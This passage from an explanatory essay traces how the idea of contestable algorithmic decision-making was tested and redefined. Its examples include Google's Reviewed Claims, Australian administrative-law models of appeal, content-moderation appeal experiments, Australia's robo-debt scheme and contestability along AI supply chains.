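The first is choosing claims worth checking. The most promising systems had a precision of 0.23, so more than three in four of their suggestions were unhelpful. In an early experiment, a similar system overwhelmed fact-checkers with poor suggestions. Lurie proposes showing fact-checkers which features led to each suggestion, giving them sliders to adjust how much those features count, and making it easy to disagree. One fact-checker might then give more weight to politicians and another to the environment. These proposals suit the expert-centred model well, because the fact-checkers use the system and know what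 they are looking for. But Lurie also cites an experiment in which people could use sliders to express their confidence in an automated fact-checker's results and still trusted its original predictions too much.

The second task is claim matching, which links a new article to an existing fact-check of the same claim. Google used it in Reviewed Claims, a feature that ran from November 2017 to January 2018. When someone searched for certain news publishers, a panel beside the results listed claims from the publishers' articles with related fact-checks. Software had matched about half of these fact-checks, while others named the publisher directly.

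Conservative outlets complained that Google was targeting them unfairly. They had no easy way to appeal, so they published angry articles, which the mainstream press took up. Google first removed a few matches and then withdrew the whole feature, explaining that "we are unable to deliver the quality we'd like for users". Lurie analysed twelve of the publishers' articles and found five complaints:

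1. The fact-check had not found the claim false.
2. The article was satire.
3. The fact-check dealt with a different claim.
4. It dealt with a minor detail of the article.
5. The article was only reporting facts and made no broader political claim.

She thinks a robust appeals process could have resolved every complaint except the last, which raises the question of what fact-checks are for. The first and third look easiest to resolve, since a reviewer could compare the two texts. Deciding whether a detail is minor takes more judgement, and a publisher has an obvious interest in the answer.

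The publishers changed the system, but crudely. Withdrawing the feature removed the good matches with the bad, along with the fact-checks that had named a publisher and needed no matching. Readers who found the panels useful had no say. An appeals process might have preserved more of the panels, but someone would have had to rule on each complaint, and Lurie observes that platforms prefer to appear neutral and avoid responsibility for the fact-checks they display.

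Lurie concludes that Kluttz and colleagues' model is too narrow for claim-matching systems. Fact-checkers are experts, but they usually stop working on an article once they publish it, and claim matching does not imitate anything they do. Some matching systems learn from labels provided by novice crowd workers. Publishers and readers may have more at stake in the result than fact-checkers do. Lurie suggests that software meant to protect readers from misinformation should perhaps be accountable mainly to them. She also worries that a more visible appeals process could reduce trust in fact-checks, since most people seem unaware that fact-checkers issue corrections.

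### Contestability and contestation

In *Designing for Contestation*, from the workshop's proceedings, Lyons and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by dividing the concept in two. They distinguish designing for contestability, which lets expert users explore a machine-learning system and give it feedback to improve decisions, from designing for contestation, which gives decision subjects the means to appeal. An appeal need not involve interacting with the software, which may sometimes be inappropriate for the person being judged.

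Contestability and contestation therefore need different tests of success. A developer could evaluate contestability by checking whether decisions improve. Evaluating contestation also means checking whether the person had a fair chance to make her case, even if she lost.

Lyons and colleagues use Australian administrative law as a model of contestation. It governs how people challenge decisions by government departments, such as a refusal of welfare or a visa. They derive questions for designers from the law's main features, which the table below condenses.

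| What the law provides | What a designer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Only people affected by a decision can appeal, and some decisions are not reviewable | Who can contest, and which decisions? |
| Good practice is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond | What would give her a fair hearing? |
| Notice of the decision comes with information about review | How will she hear of it, and what should the interface tell her? |
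| She can request the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons | What would a statement of reasons look like for an algorithm? |
| The department usually reviews its own decision first, and outside review may follow | Will a person or an algorithm review it, and would an algorithm just repeat the result? |
| Different reviewers have different powers | Can she contest the training data or the rules, and who can make a new decision? |

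The last row depends on the legal distinction between merits review and judicial review. A merits reviewer considers the facts, law and policy, decides whether the original decision was right, and can replace it. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. If the counsellor's clinic had similar arrangements, a merits reviewer could listen to the session and cancel the retraining. A judicial reviewer could find that the clinic had ignored her evidence and send the case back, but the supervisor could then consider the evidence properly and order retraining again.

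These questions are more concrete than anything in the workshop's two descriptions, but the lead author chose the legal features informally, using her legal training and experience in government. The group planned to refine them through interviews and further research. The law was also designed for human officials, who can usually state their reasons, and Lyons and colleagues accept that a black-box system may be unable to give an equivalent statement. They suggest that counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the facts would have altered the result, could sometimes help without revealing how the model works.

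### When the user is not the subject

The therapist in the 2017 case could open the report, knew what had happened in the session and had a reason to dispute a low score. In most other cases, the access, the knowledge and the motive are split between different people. A judge can see a risk score and disregard it, while the defendant knows more about her own life and has far more to lose. An interface that helps the judge will help the defendant only if the judge uses it on her behalf.

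The probation officers in Christin's research show how uncertain that is. They were experts, and their contesting of a tool probably gave some defendants fairer scores. But an officer can raise a score as easily as lower it, and the defendant may never learn that anyone changed the criteria. If she appeals, she may think she is disputing the software when she is disputing the officer's judgement. A contestable tool for experts would therefore need to record their changes and show them to the people affected, or it could make contestation harder.

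Burrell and colleagues also question whether it is fair to rely on the subjects, since the groups that a system misjudges most often would do most of the work of reporting its errors. In the earlier bank example, the error rate was 12% for applicants who had taken parental leave and 8% for others, so the parents would have to file 50% more appeals per person to reach the same result. Burrell and colleagues suggest enlisting allies and organised groups, and paying outsiders to find unfairness, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws.

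Later descriptions of contestability did not settle who the challenger was. The University of Melbourne's *Challenging decisions made by algorithm*, a page about research by Lyons and colleagues, says that in HCI the people affected by a decision interact with the system to shape it, although the group's workshop paper had assigned that role to experts. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) wrote of users shaping decisions "from within the system". On social media, the person whose post a platform removes is also a user, so the roles of user and affected person overlap, much as they did for the therapists. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), a proposal for another CSCW workshop, described HCI and CSCW research as making AI contestable "to developers and end users", which leaves out defendants and the Houston teachers, who were neither.

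## How did the idea fare when it was tested and redefined after 2019?

The organisers of the 2019 workshop expected contestability to make decisions seem more legitimate, but an experiment in 2020 gave this little support. Kluttz and colleagues saw contestability mainly as a way for professionals to engage with their tools, and wanted people to raise challenges within the system instead of in a separate appeal. Australian organisations saw it mainly as protection for the people whom decisions affect. In the best-documented cases where a faulty system was changed, the pressure to change it came from outside the system.

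### Appeals and perceived fairness

Two of the workshop's organisers soon tested the claim about legitimacy on social media. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on content moderation, the process by which platforms remove posts and suspend accounts. They gave participants unfavourable decisions and compared several forms of appeal with a baseline that offered none. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decisions, and how much control participants felt they had.

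None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions compared with having no appeal, which surprised the researchers. If a chance to speak were enough to make a decision seem legitimate, at least one of the designs should have done better than no appeal. A small benefit is still possible, but there was no sign of the large one a designer might have hoped for.

The appeals people wrote suggest a reason. Some disputed the decision, but others objected to content moderation itself, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. A form that can only restore a post does little for someone who thinks software should not be judging posts at all. People who believe that Facebook does what it wants may also see an appeal form as one more thing that Facebook controls.

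Vaccaro and her co-authors continued to pursue contestability. They ended their paper with suggestions for designing it and a discussion of the difficulties. Vaccaro and Karahalios later asked users what they would build instead.

### What a simulated appeal leaves out

The appeals in the experiment were simulated, so no participant was trying to recover their own account. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), people who appeal in real life usually believe sincerely that they broke no rule, and they care enough about the decision to spend time on it. An experiment also includes people who would not have appealed, and their opinion of the process may be a poor guide to how it seems to someone whose income depends on their account.

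Real appeals can also be worse than simulated ones. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious barriers when they appealed to the platforms to restore their accounts, and found the process opaque and unjust. These interviews can't show how often appeals fail, but they show that a more realistic test would not necessarily have favoured appeals.

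An average rating can also hide opposite effects on winners and losers. Suppose a share w of people win their appeals and then rate the platform's fairness g points higher, while the others lose and rate it l points lower. The average changes by

wg − (1 − w)l.

Winning an appeal might raise a person's rating of the platform by one point, and losing might lower it by half a point. If a third of the people who appealed won, their average rating would not change (1/3 − 1/3 = 0), although every one of them had changed their opinion. If half won, the average would rise by a quarter of a point. To find such effects, researchers have to tell people how their appeals ended and compare those who won with those who lost.

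### Whether people liked the result

Two other experiments suggest that people judge a decision more by its result than by who made it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who was said to have made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier research had suggested that juries would seem the most legitimate because they are independent and represent the public. But whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who was said to have made it.

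Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found something similar when they allocated university course topics to 329 people. The procedure was the same for everyone, but some were told that a lecturer had made the allocation and others that an AI had. People's views of the allocation depended on how favourable their topic was, but not on who they were told had chosen it.

Neither experiment included an appeal, and a dull course topic matters much less than a lost job. But the experiments do suggest a simple explanation for the 2020 result. The participants faced an unfavourable decision, and an appeal form did not make it more favourable.

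In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from research on an algorithm for distributing goods. There, contestable design improved perceived fairness across the board by letting people discover the limits of any possible decision. For example, if an algorithm gives one of three housemates the only large bedroom, the other two can try out different arrangements and find that each one leaves somebody worse off. They may then resent the algorithm less. Someone whose post has disappeared sees only her own case, and an ordinary appeal form gives her no such trade-off to explore. This may be why contestability helped with distributing goods but not with content moderation.

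Good ratings would not prove that a system was contestable. In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) reports that control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. But the appeals did not improve users' perceptions, even though users had called for human review of automated decisions. The counsellor at the clinic would find it more useful than ratings to know how many wrong scores the clinic corrects after an objection, how long each correction takes, and whether the same error comes back the next month.

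### Protection for the people affected

The other early claim was about who would do the challenging. Kluttz and colleagues had written mostly about doctors and lawyers, but the organisations that might have to set up contestation processes were thinking of other people. The Australian government consulted on its proposed AI principles between 5 April and 31 May 2019, several months before the workshop in Austin. It received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons and colleagues searched these for words such as "contest", "appeal" and "redress", and analysed the relevant passages in the 65 that used them. The submissions came from universities, public bodies, community groups and companies as large as Microsoft.

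The respondents agreed that contestability was about protecting individuals, whatever status they gave it as a principle. Organisations that use AI have power over the people they judge, and opaque software adds to that power because only the organisation can see how it works. Many respondents therefore wanted a right that people could enforce. The Law Council of Australia thought there could be "no proper form of contestability without enforceability". Others asked for remedies, such as compensation or a new decision.

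Most of the processes proposed in the submissions already existed for human decisions. A person would first complain to the organisation, and could then go to an ombudsman, a regulator, a tribunal or a court. The college that represents radiologists wanted patients to keep using existing health complaints bodies. National Australia Bank argued that the same accountability should apply whether a person or an AI made the decision. None of the submissions described in detail how a person would start a challenge, for instance whether on a screen or by letter.

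The idea of expert engagement appeared in only a few places. Some submissions from the health sector considered how clinicians could contest a system's output within the system. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, suggested designing due process into AI systems, though to benefit the people subject to the systems' decisions. Lyons and colleagues stress how much these proposals differed from most of the others, which placed review outside the software and after the decision.

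This does not mean that Australian organisations had considered the HCI researchers' idea and rejected it. The government's draft principle already called for an efficient process by which people could challenge an algorithm that affected them, so anyone commenting on it would naturally write about affected people and appeals. Lyons and colleagues suggest other reasons too. Existing processes may be the best ones, or people may prefer what they know or find it hard to imagine anything else.

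The sample also left out many of the people contestability was supposed to protect. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, and Lyons and colleagues warn that vulnerable communities, which such systems often affect most severely, were poorly represented. A welfare claimant, for example, might care more about reaching someone by telephone than about an ombudsman's powers.

Little new evidence emerged that contestable design helps expert users. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it had proved beneficial to professionals in practice, citing lawyers' document-sorting software as one example. In interviews, however, lawyers had shown little interest in questioning that software.

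### Who else might object

Several of the Australian submissions proposed letting people contest decisions on someone else's behalf. An AI system is more likely to harm people as members of a group than through errors specific to one person, so respondents proposed class actions, which also cost each person less than a separate case. Victoria's information commissioner would even have allowed challenges from people whom an algorithm might affect in the future.

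A class action would suit the parents at the imaginary bank. Each parent sees only one refusal, and few could afford to investigate the career-break rule by themselves. Together they could compare their refusals and pay one expert. As the early texts described them, neither the counsellor's comment box nor the doctor's risk screen allowed a group challenge, because both were designed for one person disputing one result.

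Respondents also worried about leaving the work to the people harmed. A forum run by the accountancy firm KPMG argued that organisations should look for harm themselves, since the burden "shouldn't rest solely with victims". Others recommended audits, monitoring and independent oversight. The 2017 strategies had included monitoring as one part of a contestable design, but these respondents saw it as a separate safeguard, needed because they thought contesting would not be enough.

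### A definition covering the whole life of a system

By 2022, Alfrink and colleagues had defined contestable AI in a way that covered both kinds of challenger. They described a contestable AI system as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, from design and development until it is no longer in use. They wanted systems to respond to everyone affected, directly or indirectly, while keeping a role for the professionals in charge.

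At the bank, this would mean parents could dispute the meaning of "continuously employed" while the bank was still planning its software. Later, a loan officer could override a refusal, and a refused applicant could appeal. The 2017 definition, which Alfrink and colleagues quote as "humans challenging machine predictions", was narrower, because a bank that had not yet built its software would have no predictions to challenge.

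The wider definition draws heavily on Almada's contestability by design and has a similar weakness. A bank could hold one meeting with parents before launch, refuse every later appeal and still advertise its software as contestable by design. Strictly, the bank would fail the definition, which requires openness throughout, but an outsider can check whether an appeal succeeded much more easily than whether a planning meeting changed anything.

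Alfrink and colleagues based their account of contestability on research published between 2016 and 2021, and offered it as a starting point for later testing. The account shows what researchers had come to mean by the term, but not whether systems designed to be contestable make fewer mistakes.

### Appeals that leave the system unchanged

The argument for building challenges into a system is strongest where individual appeals succeed but nothing else changes. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of Lance Brown Eyes, whose Facebook account was suspended under a rule requiring real names. The software that enforced the rule kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as his or Lone Hill. Many appealed, and Facebook restored Brown Eyes's name, but the automated systems did not change. The community eventually went to the press and persuaded Facebook to change the process.

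Something similar happened on a far larger scale in Australia, where for four years the government used an automated system, now known as "robo-debt", to compare welfare payments with tax returns and demand money back. The law required the government to prove a debt, but its letters pressed people to prove that they did not owe one. As Lyons and colleagues recount, some people went to the appeals tribunal, which overturned debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. Many people who received a notice had never contested it.

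Both cases support the early complaint that separate appeals address results but not rules. They give less support to the proposed solution. A button on the debt letter would have made it easier to object, and more people might have done so, but the government already knew from the tribunal what was wrong. The welfare claimants lacked someone with the power to stop the system once an appeal had exposed the fault. The pressure came from the press in Facebook's case and from a court case in Australia.

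Appeals may even help protect a bad system. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have resisted reform by claiming standard appeals were enough to correct any errors. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence, after lawful design and consultation with the people affected.

They also consider a suggestion of Almada's that falls between an internal challenge and an outside appeal. A trusted third party could run an algorithm that reviewed decisions automatically, without forcing a company to reveal how its software worked. This would be fast and could cover every decision. But if the algorithm only checked whether the bank had followed its rules, it would approve the refusal of every parent who had taken leave.

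### What users designed for themselves

After the disappointing experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues asked people outside the professions how they would shape moderation. In June 2020 they held nine online workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists. Each workshop started from a real case, such as that of Francie Latour, who posted on Facebook about a man who had shouted racist abuse at her two young sons in a grocery shop. Facebook deleted the post, which repeated his words, within 20 minutes.

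The researchers described contestability as "in band", meaning that people routinely challenge and reshape decisions within the system. But much of what the participants designed depended on other people. One suggested picking a thousand Facebook users at random and asking them whether to allow a piece of content. Others wanted an elected board that would set standards and hear disputes. Several wanted to speak to a moderator by telephone or video, or to get help making their case. In an exercise with an imaginary magic mug, one participant wished for money to hire lawyers and force the platform to change.

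An important reason for these proposals was that participants thought community members would have the cultural knowledge to recognise a reclaimed insult, or a post like Latour's that quotes abuse to condemn it. They also thought users might take criticism from their own community more seriously than a deletion by Facebook, which they could blame on the algorithm.

The participants found many faults in their own ideas. A majority vote could silence the minorities who needed protection, and people with extreme views might be the most eager to volunteer. Ordinary users would have to look at disturbing material. Participants also disagreed about whether outsiders could judge a community's posts at all. Pan and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution about juries, since Facebook users found them less legitimate than expert panels. But a jury drawn at random from all users might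 not have the local knowledge that these participants wanted.

Users' lack of leverage was another obstacle. One participant expected Instagram to tell unhappy users to leave, because it had "100 million other people" on the app, and thought that only overwhelming numbers of users could force it to act. This view is much closer to Hirsch's thesis on activist design than to his later paper on software for therapists. The workshops were small and asked participants to imagine systems that nobody had built, so the results are better evidence of what people felt they lacked than of what would work. Vaccaro's dissertation describes the missing support as representation, argumentation, access and compassion. A software company could offer some help with argumentation through its interface, but it would have to share power to give users representation.

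An appeal also does not work better just because it takes place inside an app. Participants in the study of Instagram and TikTok used the platforms' own appeals, and one of the study's metaphors for the process is an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". Such a process falls short of what Vaccaro and colleagues meant by "in band" because it does not oblige the platform to reconsider its rules.

### Where one system ends and the next begins

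*From Stem to Stern*, the proposal for the 2024 CSCW workshop, addressed contestability along AI value chains, the series of organisations that supply the data, models and services behind a finished product. The early texts had hardly touched this difficulty. When Hirsch and colleagues wrote about CORE-MI in 2017, the people who designed the reports were working with the people who built the model. Many organisations now buy their software from a company that has bought parts of it from others.

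Suppose the counsellor's clinic rents its scoring software from one company, which pays a second company to transcribe speech and a third for the language model that assigns the scores. The transcription software keeps misinterpreting one client's accent, so the counsellor's reflections make no sense in the transcript and her scores fall. She objects, her supervisor listens to the recording, and the clinic corrects the score. This is a success by the standards of 2017, but the fault lies with the transcription company, which has no contract with the clinic and may never hear of the complaint. Counsellors at other clinics will keep losing points for the same reason.
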